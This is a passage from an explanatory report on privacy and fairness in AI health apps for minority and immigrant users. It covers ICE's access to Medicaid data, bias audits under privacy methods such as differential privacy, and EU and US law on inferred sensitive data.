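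When the states asked what had happened to the copies held by contractors, the government answered that ICE had shared the data in a Microsoft Teams chat and that the data was no longer there. Deleting a file from a chat does not delete copies people have already downloaded. The government also produced a redacted transcript in which ICE staff appear to ask Palantir to delete the file. Palantir did not immediately tell Joffe-Block whether it had done so.

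This shows that an agency can lose track of health-related data even under a federal judge's supervision, though it doesn't prove that anyone was arrested because of the improperly shared files.

The limits on sharing have changed several times since. Adlin (2026) reported in *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight* that the government agreed on 30 April 2026 to stop using the 22 states' data for immigration enforcement until Chhabria clarified his order. In late May, Chhabria paused the sharing itself. On 3 September, he ruled that ICE may not have the Medicaid data of immigrants with valid, unexpired visas, according to *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* (Becker's).

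That ruling left the position of two groups unclear: people with Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), which shields some immigrants who came to the country as children, and people with Temporary Protected Status, which is for those from countries too dangerous to return to. Chhabria was sceptical about giving ICE their data and told the two sides to negotiate protection for people who are in the country lawfully but temporarily. Becker's did not report whether the pause from May was still in force.

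The December conditions protect only data from the 22 states, and other courts may decide differently. In September 2026 a New York judge refused to block a federal plan to share aid recipients' information with Homeland Security and other agencies, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*.

### What Medicaid's case means for a health app

The case does not show that ICE has obtained records from an AI health app. The law that Chhabria relied on covers records held by government agencies, so ICE could not use it to demand a private company's files. ICE would need a subpoena or warrant, or a company willing to sell or hand over the data.

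Some of the lessons still apply to health apps. ICE wanted addresses, not diagnoses, and a health app often holds an address or enough location data to work one out. Developers who guard medical details but treat contact details as routine could therefore leave the information ICE wanted poorly protected. Patients had also given their addresses under a policy that the government later changed. A company can change its policy too, or go bankrupt and sell its users' data along with the business.

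Health data can harm people other than the patient. Suppose a seven-year-old citizen has Medicaid and lives with a father who is in the country illegally. The child's record doesn't mention the father's immigration status, but it does contain their address. Chhabria noted that the agencies' policies were unclear about such mixed-status households, which is one reason he barred the agencies from sharing any data about citizens. Such a family might reasonably hesitate to connect the child's asthma inhaler to an app.

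### Do people avoid care or hide information?

The states in the Medicaid lawsuit told the court that this kind of hesitation had already caused harm. Their evidence included declarations from senior Medicaid officials in California, Washington, Maryland and Delaware, and from representatives of health-care providers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, the declarations described immigrants leaving Medicaid out of fear and using less emergency and preventive care.

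These officials are well placed to notice such changes, but they made the declarations to win a case. Chhabria accepted in August 2025 that the states were likely to suffer irreparable harm. The New York judge, who was considering different challengers and programmes, found that nonprofits had not shown such harm to aid recipients. Neither judge estimated how many people avoided care.

A fall in enrolment would not prove that fear had driven people out of Medicaid either, because people also leave when they find a better job, leave the country or stop qualifying. A researcher could compare citizen children of immigrant parents with citizen children in the same counties whose parents were born in the United States. If enrolment fell by 8% in the first group and 3% in the second, fear might explain the five-percentage-point difference, provided no other change had affected only one group.

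Researchers have sometimes found minorities more willing to share data than people commonly assume. The review of research enrolment and the audits of Māori ethnicity records both pointed to the practices of researchers and clinics more than to patients' reluctance. But agreeing to a study or answering a receptionist is different from telling a commercial app about one's immigration status, and we can infer little from either finding about people who stay away from clinics altogether.

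Early users of ChatGPT Health also seemed to put convenience first, since they mostly ignored the separate space for health conversations. But OpenAI did not break down their behaviour by ethnicity or immigration status, and people who fear exposure may never have joined the waitlist.

Evidence that people withhold information is mostly anecdotal. Patient navigators report that some parents falsely tell doctors their baby sleeps in a crib. These parents fear disapproval rather than data brokers. The same fear could lead them to give a health app the answer they think they should give, and the app would base its advice on that answer.

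*Cautious optimism* (Townsend, Hodge and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 20 people in the United Kingdom on medical AI, collected through interviews and long questionnaires. Seventeen belonged to at least one minority or marginalised group, a category that included disability and gender as well as race, ethnicity and religion. The participants were cautiously optimistic about the technology, but all were concerned about some kind of harm. Privacy was one of several concerns, along with discrimination, worse standards of care and exclusion because of language or cost. They mostly looked to regulators to deal with these harms.

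The researchers chose participants to get as wide a range of opinions as possible, so the study can show what people worry about but not how many share those worries. It also did not follow the participants to see whether they used medical AI or told it the truth. Opinions about privacy may not predict behaviour, since somebody can dislike a company's privacy policy and still use its app every day, or stop seeing a doctor without ever mentioning data privacy.

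### Why small groups also need to share data

If members of a minority withhold their data because of these risks, they may get worse care. Gaps in the data already make genetic tests less useful to people of non-European ancestry. Similar gaps in Scottish health records hid Gypsy/Travellers' higher risk of severe COVID-19, and a health service cannot offer a group extra protection without knowing that it is at higher risk.

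With more records, a developer can also tell whether an app is failing a group. Suppose an app gives bad advice to five of its 25 Somali users, or 20%. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 41%, so the developer could not tell a minor fault from a serious one. If the app gave bad advice to 500 of 2,500 Somali users, the plausible range would narrow to between 18% and 22%. If the rate among other users were 10%, the developer would then know that the app was serving Somali users worse.

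Migrants could also benefit more directly. Matlin and colleagues list translation, access to health information, prevention and personalised treatment among the possible benefits of AI, particularly for people who find it hard to see a doctor in person. Most of these services need some personal data. For example, an app needs data on the tablets and herbal remedies a user takes to warn her that a remedy interferes with her tablets.

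Small groups have the most to gain from additional records, but their members are also the easiest to identify. A Somali woman who shares her records slightly improves the advice for thousands of others, including those who shared nothing, but if a neighbour identifies her, she suffers the consequences alone. She may therefore have good reason to refuse, even if her community would be better off if everyone agreed. For that reason, some Indigenous peoples want the community to have a say in how others use its data, rather than leaving the decision to each member.

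The benefits of sharing data support some data flows but not others. Flo's users gained nothing when their answers went to Meta, and ICE's access to patients' addresses did not improve anyone's diabetes. A developer has to count mistakes by group to find out whether its advice is worse for Somali users, but it can do this without sending anyone's phone identifier to an advertiser.

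## Can systems be made fairer without collecting more sensitive data?

To check an app for bias, a developer needs a list of which users belong to each group, but an advertiser or a deportation agency might also want that list. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) describe this conflict at LinkedIn in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*. They warn that misuse of ethnicity data does most harm to the people a bias check should protect, but that serious bias could go unnoticed without a check.

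Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk (2024), in *Revisiting Technical Bias Mitigation Strategies*, report that most health insurers do not collect characteristics such as race. Their software can still be biased, because a program can pick up the same information from other data. For example, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that AI can infer a patient's self-reported race from medical images. A company that doesn't record ethnicity can therefore have a biased system without being able to detect the bias.

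Some repairs need no new data, such as steering a model's internal numbers or giving it instructions written by clinicians, but a developer still has to check whether they help every group. Leaving aside whether the law permits a company to use sensitive data for such checks, the main options are:

| Option | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Optional self-description | Users choose what to disclose, and can correct it | Few people answer, and the company holds their answers |
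| Asking about a practice | Users need not state a religion or ethnicity | The developer cannot compare ethnic or religious groups |
| Audits on a volunteer panel | Other users disclose nothing new | Volunteers may differ from other users |
| Estimated ethnicity | Nobody has to state an ethnicity | Errors blur the differences between groups |
| Processing on the user's device | Raw data stays on the phone | The company cannot see whom the app is failing |
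| Federated learning (training one model across many sites) | Records stay at each site | What the sites share can still leak |
| Synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) | Auditors never see real patients | The imitation may be worst for rare groups |
| Differential privacy (adding controlled noise to results) | Results reveal little about any one person | Noise hides small groups |

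### Asking about lunch instead of religion

Nadia's app would do better to ask "Do you want your midday reminder this month?" than "Are you fasting?" The fasting question would also be useful for someone who is fasting before a blood test or for another religion, but Nadia would rather keep her answer to it private. The app should put the reminder question to every user. If it asked only the users it had labelled as probably Muslim, the question would reveal that label to anyone looking at the screen.

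Asking users directly also avoids some errors of inference. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, a review from August 2026, describes software that inferred patients' social circumstances from their health records and performed worse for non-white and Hispanic patients than for white ones. Another model in the review showed no meaningful racial gap, so a developer would have to test a model to know whether it performs worse for minorities.

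The developer can use answers about lunch to compare people who keep the reminder with people who cancel it, but not to find out whether the app gives Muslim families worse advice in general. For a meal planner, the first comparison may be more useful.

For comparing ethnic groups, the most accurate source is usually the user's own description, entered voluntarily and visible in a profile that she can correct or delete. But only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have filled in its voluntary survey, and Osoba and colleagues found that these members differ systematically from those who have not. If an app had 500 Somali-speaking users and the same share answered, its developer would have 30 records.

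A developer can pay a panel of volunteers from different backgrounds to test the app, while an outside research group keeps their personal details so that the developer does not have to collect them. Panel members can judge whether the advice suits their lives, which the developer cannot tell from an ethnicity code. However, people who fear exposure are the least likely to join, so the panel may miss problems that would affect them.

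### Estimating ethnicity without labelling anyone

LinkedIn found its survey too sparse, so it estimates ethnicity from surnames and locations, using the method described earlier. It does not give anyone a label. A member with an 80% chance of belonging to a group counts as 0.8 of a person in that group's results:

Estimated error rate for a group = sum of (each user's probability of membership × whether the system failed that user) ÷ sum of the probabilities

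One team at LinkedIn holds the estimates and another holds the test results. The teams combine this data in encrypted form, decrypt only the totals for each group, and then delete the individual estimates. The system is in regular use, and published checks using it found little bias in two ranking systems. This shows that a large company can check for bias without keeping a table of its users' ethnicities.

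The results are weaker evidence that small groups are doing well. In one of the two checks, the researchers merged six ethnic categories into two to get enough data, so the average could have hidden a problem that affected only Native Americans.

Estimation also makes gaps look smaller. Suppose an app gives bad advice to 20% of a minority and 10% of everyone else. It has 1,000 users in a neighbourhood where 60% belong to the minority and 1,000 in another where 10% do. If the developer knows only the neighbourhood, the calculation goes as follows:

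- Bad advice reaches 16% of users in the first neighbourhood (0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10%) and 11% in the second.
- The minority's estimated rate is (0.6 × 16% + 0.1 × 11%) ÷ 0.7 = 15.3%.
- The estimated rate for everyone else is (0.4 × 16% + 0.9 × 11%) ÷ 1.3 = 12.5%.

The real gap is 10 percentage points, but it appears as less than three when ethnicity is estimated. Using surnames would make the estimate more accurate, but many people's surnames reveal little about their ethnicity. A finding of "no significant difference" based on estimated ethnicity is therefore weak evidence that a system is fair.

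### Keeping the data where it is

A phone can store Nadia's profile and choose her reminders without sending either to the company. A subpoena to the company would then produce much less data, although a relative who unlocks the phone could still read everything. However, a phone runs smaller models than a data centre, and the developer never learns that the app is cancelling lunch reminders for the wrong people.

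Federated learning lets the developer train a model on data that stays on phones or in hospitals. Each site trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters. A central server averages the changes and sends out an updated model.

*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that this does not guarantee privacy by itself. Attackers can sometimes work backwards from the shared changes to the patients' data. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review of 74 medical studies, describes attempts to reconstruct patients' images this way. Adding noise to the changes made the reconstructions much worse but did not always stop the leak.

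Synthetic data are artificial records generated by a program that has learned the patterns in real ones. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes giving such records to auditors. However, a generator learns common patterns best. If its training data include only a few Somali patients, it may produce artificial ones who resemble everybody else, and auditors would then find no problem. Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, cite research in which private synthetic data kept overall accuracy but often worsened fairness for minority groups.

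### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a result can reveal about any one person. The publisher adds random noise, so that the result would look much the same with or without her record. The definition covers every pair of datasets that differ by one person, and every possible result:

Probability of the result with her data ≤ e^ε × probability of the result without her data

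Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller value is stricter. Many versions also add a tiny allowance, delta, for cases where the limit fails. Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 50% chance that Nadia's record is in a diabetes study. The published result can raise that belief only so far:

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
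| 4.5 | 90 | 98.9% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

These are worst cases, and a real attacker would usually learn less. But an epsilon of 10 gives almost no mathematical guarantee of privacy, so the review's description of this level as "strong" is generous.

A smaller epsilon means more noise. A common method for publishing a count adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, or 10 when epsilon is 0.1. An error of 10 is 1% of a count of 1,000 but 50% of a count of 20. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) gives the same reason why noise affects smaller groups more.

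Epsilon also works as a privacy budget, because every new result about the same people reveals a little more about them. A company that wants a total epsilon of 1 and publishes ten counts about the same users can allot only 0.1 to each count. Frequent bias checks therefore use up the budget faster.

The publisher can instead add noise to each person's answer before using it. LinkedIn does this to its survey with an epsilon of 4.5, which randomly changes about 5.3% of answers to one of the other five categories. If 100 of 10,000 respondents belong to a small group, about 95 of them keep the right label, but about 104 of the other 9,900 people get that label by chance, so more than half of the people with the label don't belong to the group. An analyst who knows the rate of random changes can correct the total, but the corrected count will still typically be off by about 10.

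Adding noise only to published results does not protect the original database. The agency that oversees Medicaid could have published perfectly private statistics and still sent ICE the patients' addresses. The only ways to reduce what a government can demand are to collect less data, delete it, or scramble answers before storing them.

### How noise makes models less accurate

Developers can also train a model with differential privacy, so that it reveals little about the people in its training data. This method caps how much each training example can change the model's parameters, then adds noise to the combined change. Examples from a rare group tend to produce larger changes because the model has not learned them yet, so the cap reduces their effect most. Because there are few of these examples, the noise can also obscure their combined effect.

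Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They cut the number of training examples of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 to represent a minority. Private training, with an epsilon of about 6, reduced accuracy on the digit 8 from 97% to 77%, but on the digit 2 only from 99% to 98%. The cap alone reduced accuracy on the digit 8 to 93%, so most of the loss came from combining the cap with noise. In tests with people's data, accuracy also fell more for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African American English.

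Later work found that the effect is common but not inevitable. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports that on two standard datasets, the minority did not always lose more accuracy than the majority. Suleymanov and colleagues used a wider range of datasets and found that private training reliably made it harder to tell whose records a model had learned from, but left predictions for some under-represented groups close to guesswork.

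Those groups may not even get the same protection in return. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) calculated a separate epsilon for each group and found that groups with less accurate predictions generally had weaker privacy. A model that guessed gender from photographs was least accurate for Asian faces, and their average epsilon was 35.1% higher than that of the group with the most accurate predictions.

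### Results on health data

The review of 74 medical studies found that private models often stayed usable at an epsilon near 10 but lost much of their accuracy near 1. Accuracy held up better for chest scans than for skin images, speech or wearable-sensor data, which is a problem for health apps. Only five studies examined fairness, and only one of those compared racial groups.

The largest recent test is more encouraging. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained models to find signs of disease in 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. Some models had already been trained on other chest X-rays, some on ordinary photographs, and some had no earlier training. The table shows their average scores, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, and how much private training at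 an epsilon of 1 or less lowered them.

| Earlier training | Score without privacy | Score with privacy | Drop overall | Drop in the worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 87.1 | 82.1 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| Photographs | 84.6 | 66.8 | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| None | 63.9 | 52.1 | 11.8 | 11.4 |

A model already trained on chest X-rays has less to learn from the noisy data, so its performance falls less. The worst-performing subgroup's score fell by about as much as the average, so the privacy protection did not affect it disproportionately here. But the subgroups were men, women and three broad age bands, all much larger than most ethnic minorities. The datasets' patient lists did not record race or ethnicity, so the researchers could not test the effect on racial or ethnic groups without more sensitive data.

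*Differentially Private Modeling of Disease Transmission within Human Contact Networks* (2026) compared racial groups. Private training added very little bias to its simulated outbreaks, except in a few cases with an epsilon of 1 or less. This result is reassuring for epidemic models, but a coaching app has to be accurate about individuals.

A developer also has to decide what each privacy guarantee covers, such as a single record or all of one patient's data. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues protected each X-ray rather than each patient, and a patient could have several. The difference would matter more in Nadia's app, which might hold a thousand of her glucose readings, because hiding the influence of one reading would do little to hide their combined influence.

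### When a group is too small to measure

In the earlier example, 25 Somali users were too few to show whether an app was failing them, and that would be true even with perfect labels and no added noise. The problem grows when a developer combines several characteristics. Suppose an app has 500 Somali-speaking users and gives bad advice to 20% of them, whichever way she divides the group:

| Group | Users | Bad advice | 95% confidence interval |
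|---|---|---|---|
| Somali speakers | 500 | 100 | 17–24% |
| Women among them | 250 | 50 | 16–25% |
| Those women who are over 60 | 50 | 10 | 11–33% |
| Those older women who cannot read | 15 | 3 | 7–45% |

The interval is the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. It comes from Wilson's method, which *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* describes as more stable for small samples. If 10% of other users get bad advice, the developer can be fairly confident that the app serves the first three groups worse. She cannot tell whether it also serves the last group worse, although its members may need the most help. Privacy noise with an average size of 10 would make the count of three meaningless.

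Combining characteristics also creates false alarms. Five languages, two sexes and four age bands make 40 groups. If each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a gap that isn't there, the developer should expect two false alarms even when the app treats everyone equally.

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, audited predictions about Americans' income, employment and similar matters. The audit had complete labels and excluded any group with fewer than 25 people in the test data, but rerunning it with a different random sample still changed which combination of race and sex came out worst in 58.4% of comparisons. Auditors who name the worst-served group should therefore also report how often a rerun identifies a different one.

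Tomar also found that a standard method for equalising groups' error rates reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and for the worst-served group. The audit could still show a smaller gap between groups because the method had made predictions worse for nearly everyone.

### Asking patients and clinicians who is at risk

Where the numbers are too small, people who know a tool or an illness well may still be able to say whom the tool could fail. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, tried this with three AI tools at Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California. They interviewed 20 patients, clinicians and developers individually and held two focus groups of four patients each. They asked, among other things, whether any groups were more likely to be harmed than others.

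The first tool, LabAlert, flags blood tests that are probably unnecessary because the result is unlikely to change. One clinician was worried about patients on blood thinners, who can need several more days of tests even when their results look stable. HeartRead checks recordings of the heart's electrical activity for signs of a rare thickening of the heart muscle. One of its developers warned that a pattern suggesting disease in a white patient can be normal in a young Black athlete.

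SendOff predicts who is likely to return to hospital within 30 days of going home. Patients pointed out that people with limited English might not understand which medicines to collect. A patient could return to hospital because she couldn't understand her instruction sheet, and the software would only classify her as high-risk.

The researchers used the interviews to identify 11 groups at risk, most of which a standard audit by race and sex would not have examined. None of the 73 papers they reviewed on fairness in medical AI had compared patients by English proficiency or disability.

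These concerns were raised in interviews at a single hospital system and are not measured harms. Interviews can also miss a bias that nobody has noticed. One clinician could think of no way LabAlert might be unfair to racial minorities, but that is not evidence that it is fair. The algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness also looked reasonable until researchers compared its scores with patients' health. Interviews are best used to decide which groups to check for bias, and cannot replace checking.

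Mahamadou and colleagues recommend that hospitals record patients' practical needs, such as whether they use an interpreter, their preferred language for discharge instructions and whether their housing is stable. These facts are sensitive too, since an interpreter request can be a clue to immigration status, but staff can act on them more directly than on an ethnicity code. Some improvements don't require recording which group a patient belongs to. For example, a hospital can offer every patient a choice of language for the instruction sheet instead of predicting who will need a translation.

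## What does the law require?

Nadia's health coach app guesses her religion and changes her reminders to match. Suppose it also guesses users' ethnicity from their names, recipes and sleep, and its maker sells it in the European Union (EU), the United Kingdom and the United States. In the EU and the UK, the company generally needs users' explicit consent to do this. No US federal law imposes the same requirement on apps that people download themselves, though many states have similar requirements.

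| Law | Who must act | What a user can demand | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), EU and UK versions | Any company that decides how to use her data | A copy, correction, deletion, compensation for damage | Data protection authorities and courts |
| EU AI Act | Developers of AI and organisations that use it | To know that she is dealing with AI | National regulators or the EU's AI Office |
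| HIPAA (US) | Insurers, most care providers and their contractors | A copy of her record, and an amendment if it is wrong | The federal health department and state attorneys general |
| Section 1557 (US) | Health programmes that receive federal money | Equal treatment | The federal health department and courts |
| My Health My Data Act (Washington State) | Companies that handle consumers' health data | A copy, a list of recipients, deletion | The state attorney general and courts |
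| Equality Act (Great Britain) | Service providers and public bodies | Equal treatment | Courts and the equality regulator |
| Medical-device law | Makers of software with a medical purpose | Little directly, but she can report a fault | Device regulators |

### Guessed identity under the GDPR

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from processing data "revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs", as quoted in Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive Data Under the CJEU's Spotlight*. The ban also covers health data and other sensitive information. The realistic exception for a commercial coach is the user's explicit consent.

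Nadia never told the app her religion, but the company would struggle to argue that it holds no data about it after a 2022 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The case concerned the publication in Lithuania of declarations of interests that named people's partners. The Court treated this as processing sensitive data because a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. Inside Privacy's *Special Category Data by Inference* explains that the ruling covers any data liable to reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, including ethnic origin and religion.

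A 2023 case concerned data that Meta collected about people's visits to other websites and apps. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that a national competition authority can find*, the CJEU left the German court to decide whether the data could reveal facts such as ethnicity or religion. The CJEU also held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, so the false entry saying that Nadia fasts gets the same protection as a true one.

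The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024) extended this reasoning to inferences that are only probable. A German pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines on Amazon, and a competitor objected that customers had not consented to the use of their health data. The pharmacist could not know whether customers were buying the medicines for themselves, but the Court ruled that an order can reveal something about a person's health by deduction even when the link is only probable. The seller had to explain what it did with the data and request explicit consent.

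These rulings would apply to a company even if its ethnicity classifier is often wrong. Nadia's consent to the use of her glucose readings would not cover guessing her religion, because consent has to be specific to a purpose.

It is unclear how far the rulings extend. Read literally, they could make every surname sensitive data, and a bookshop would then need explicit consent to keep a list of its customers. The Court is unlikely to have intended this. The rulings apply much more clearly to a coach that infers somebody's ethnicity from their surname and changes their meals because of it than to a bookshop that makes no such inference.

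Nadia could ask the company for a copy of her data, including its guesses about her, and would normally get it within a month. She could also complain to her national data protection authority, which can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To win compensation in court, she would have to show that she had suffered damage, which can include distress.

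Few people will sue over a lunch reminder, but others may be able to act. According to the CJEU's judgment in *Lindenapotheke* (2024), a user can authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue for her. Member states may also let such organisations act without a user's authorisation, and let competitors sue under unfair-competition law. Competitors would be protecting their own business, but the Court thought that their lawsuits could prevent many infringements.

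### A proposal to loosen the GDPR

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. A leaked draft would have limited sensitive data to information that directly reveals a sensitive fact, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*. This would have removed Article 9's protection from most guesses about ethnicity, including those based on Nadia's fasting entry. The Commission dropped this change from the published proposal.

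The remaining proposals are not law. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and that talks with the European Parliament cannot start until the Parliament agrees its own. The member states' position would keep the current definition of personal data. It also supports a new exception, with added safeguards, for using sensitive data to develop and operate AI systems, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The final wording of that exception could matter a great deal to a health coach, because "operating" a system could include advising its users.

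### What the AI Act bans and what it delays

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that sort individuals by their biometric data, such as facial features, to infer their race, religion or sexual orientation. A coach that guessed Nadia's race from a selfie would therefore be illegal, even with her consent, but the ban doesn't cover one that guesses it from her recipes, because recipes are not biometric data. Either guess could lead the coach to cancel her lunch reminder, so the legal difference has little to do with the harm to her.

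For systems that it does not ban, the Act imposes the heaviest duties on those it classes as high-risk. Their developers must manage risks, examine the training data for bias and make human oversight possible. A health coach can become high-risk in two main ways:

- It is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale, as software that guides treatment generally does.
- It does something on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency or deciding who is eligible for public health care.

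An app that only suggests evening walks would probably be neither, while one that recommends insulin doses would almost certainly be a medical device. Many products like Nadia's fall between the two. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on the classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but the technical standards were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The second group includes medical devices, as National Law Review reported.

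Products already on sale by then are also exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that launches a diabetes coach in July 2028 could avoid the new duties for as long as it makes no significant design changes. In practice the exemption may be short, since companies often replace the language model inside a product, but a small change might not count as significant.

The EU has amended the Act but not suspended it. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, points out that they rolled back nothing already in force and added two bans, on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material. Since August 2026, chatbot developers have also had to make sure users know that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Nadia would therefore know that she is talking to a machine, but this duty would not require the developer to tell her that the system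 has inferred that she is fasting.

### Permission to look for bias

The Digital Omnibus also addresses the conflict between checking an app for bias and protecting users' data. The original AI Act let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to find and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends this permission to developers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI, such as a clinic that offers patients a coach. They may use sensitive data only where strictly necessary, and must meet six conditions:

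1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
4. Nobody outside the organisation receives or sees the data.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the storage period ends, whichever comes first.
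6. Its records explain why it needed sensitive data.

Developers of an app for a small group can often meet the first condition, since synthetic data tends to imitate rare groups badly. The fourth would be a problem for a company that wants independent researchers to hold the ethnicity data, but the company could instead ask volunteers for explicit consent, which is a separate legal basis. The fifth makes regular checks harder, because a company that deletes the data after fixing one problem has to collect it again to see whether the next update caused another.

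This permission is sensible, but a company with an ordinary wellness coach does not have to use it. Article 4a states that it creates no obligation for such companies to look for bias. The article also does not allow them to use the same data to personalise advice.

Which regulator supervises an AI coach depends partly on who built the underlying model. The EU's AI Office supervises the coach if the same company or corporate group made both the coach and the general-purpose model it runs on, with exceptions where a specialist regulator is already in charge. If a start-up builds its coach on another company's model, a national authority normally supervises it.

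### HIPAA and the downloaded app

In the United States, the same software can fall under different privacy rules depending on how the user got it. The health privacy law HIPAA covers insurers, most care providers and contractors that handle patient data for them. If Nadia's hospital supplies the coach, HIPAA generally applies, and she can ask the hospital to amend a false entry in the records it uses to make decisions about her. The hospital normally has 60 days to respond, and if it refuses, she can attach a statement of disagreement to the record.

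If she downloads the coach herself, HIPAA usually doesn't apply. It also stops protecting a copy of her hospital records once she sends it to such an app. Even where HIPAA applies, a hospital does not need special permission to record or infer her ethnicity, because HIPAA has no equivalent of Article 9. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, but they can complain to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

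Where HIPAA does not apply, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, as it did against Flo. Its Health Breach Notification Rule also requires many health apps to tell users about disclosures they did not authorise. These powers are harder to use against a company that keeps data private but draws poor conclusions from it than against one that secretly sends data to advertisers.

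### Discrimination by decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. It does not cover religion. If a hospital's coach uses Nadia's surname to classify her as someone who fasts, she might have a claim based on national origin, but not on religion alone.

HHS applied the law to algorithms in a rule published in the Federal Register (2024). Section 92.210 of the rule covers "patient care decision support tools", which include simple formulas and paper flowcharts as well as AI. HHS adopted this term when it narrowed the draft rule's definition of clinical AI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Patients gain protections against discrimination telehealth and AI*. Since May 2025, hospitals and other covered organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to find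 tools that use race or another protected trait as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

A hospital could fulfil the duty to search for such tools and still miss the algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs by predicting costs, because that algorithm did not use race as an input. The general ban on discriminating through a tool would still apply. An AI coach that stores an ethnicity label is likewise easier to identify than an LLM that infers ethnicity from a conversation about food.

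A related provision requires covered organisations to have a qualified human translator review any machine translation of critical text, such as instructions that a patient must understand to take a medicine safely. The translation studies also support this check.

In *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a court has since struck down the 2024 rule's provisions on gender identity. Section 92.210 is not among the provisions listed in the Federal Register (2026), and HHS (2026) announced on 1 June that the core protections remain in effect. Hospitals must therefore still look for racial bias in their tools, but the rule no longer treats discrimination based on gender identity as sex discrimination. That is a serious loss, because some of the largest biases in recent tests of medical AI affected transgender patients.

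Enforcement has weakened too. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group more than another. Most algorithmic bias works this way. A patient can sue under Section 1557, but many courts require her to prove intentional discrimination if her claim concerns race or national origin. She also cannot recover damages for emotional distress, under a 2022 Supreme Court decision.

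### Information about clinical algorithms

A 2023 federal rule requires companies that sell certified health-record software to provide a "model card" for any predictive tool they supply as part of it. Such software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. The card lists details such as how developers tested the tool and whether it uses race, ethnicity or language, which makes it easier for hospitals to check the tool for bias.

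The government now proposes to abolish the model-card requirements. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes a plan, called HTI-5, to remove 34 of the 60 criteria in the federal certification programme for health IT and revise seven more. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the official page of the federal office for health technology, lists the complete removal of the model-card requirements among the revisions. HTI-5 was still a proposal in August 2026. Its supporters expect lower costs for software companies and hospitals. If it takes effect, hospitals that want the same information will have to demand it in their contracts, and Runquist offers sample clauses.

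Model cards would not have helped Nadia directly in any case. They are for the clinicians and hospitals that use the tool, not for patients, and the programme usually doesn't cover a coach sold through an app store.

### When a coach is a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. On 6 January 2026, it updated two guidance documents, one on wellness products and one on software that supports clinical decisions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA skipped the usual public comment and that neither document specifically mentions AI, although the agency's commissioner presented both as promoting AI innovation.

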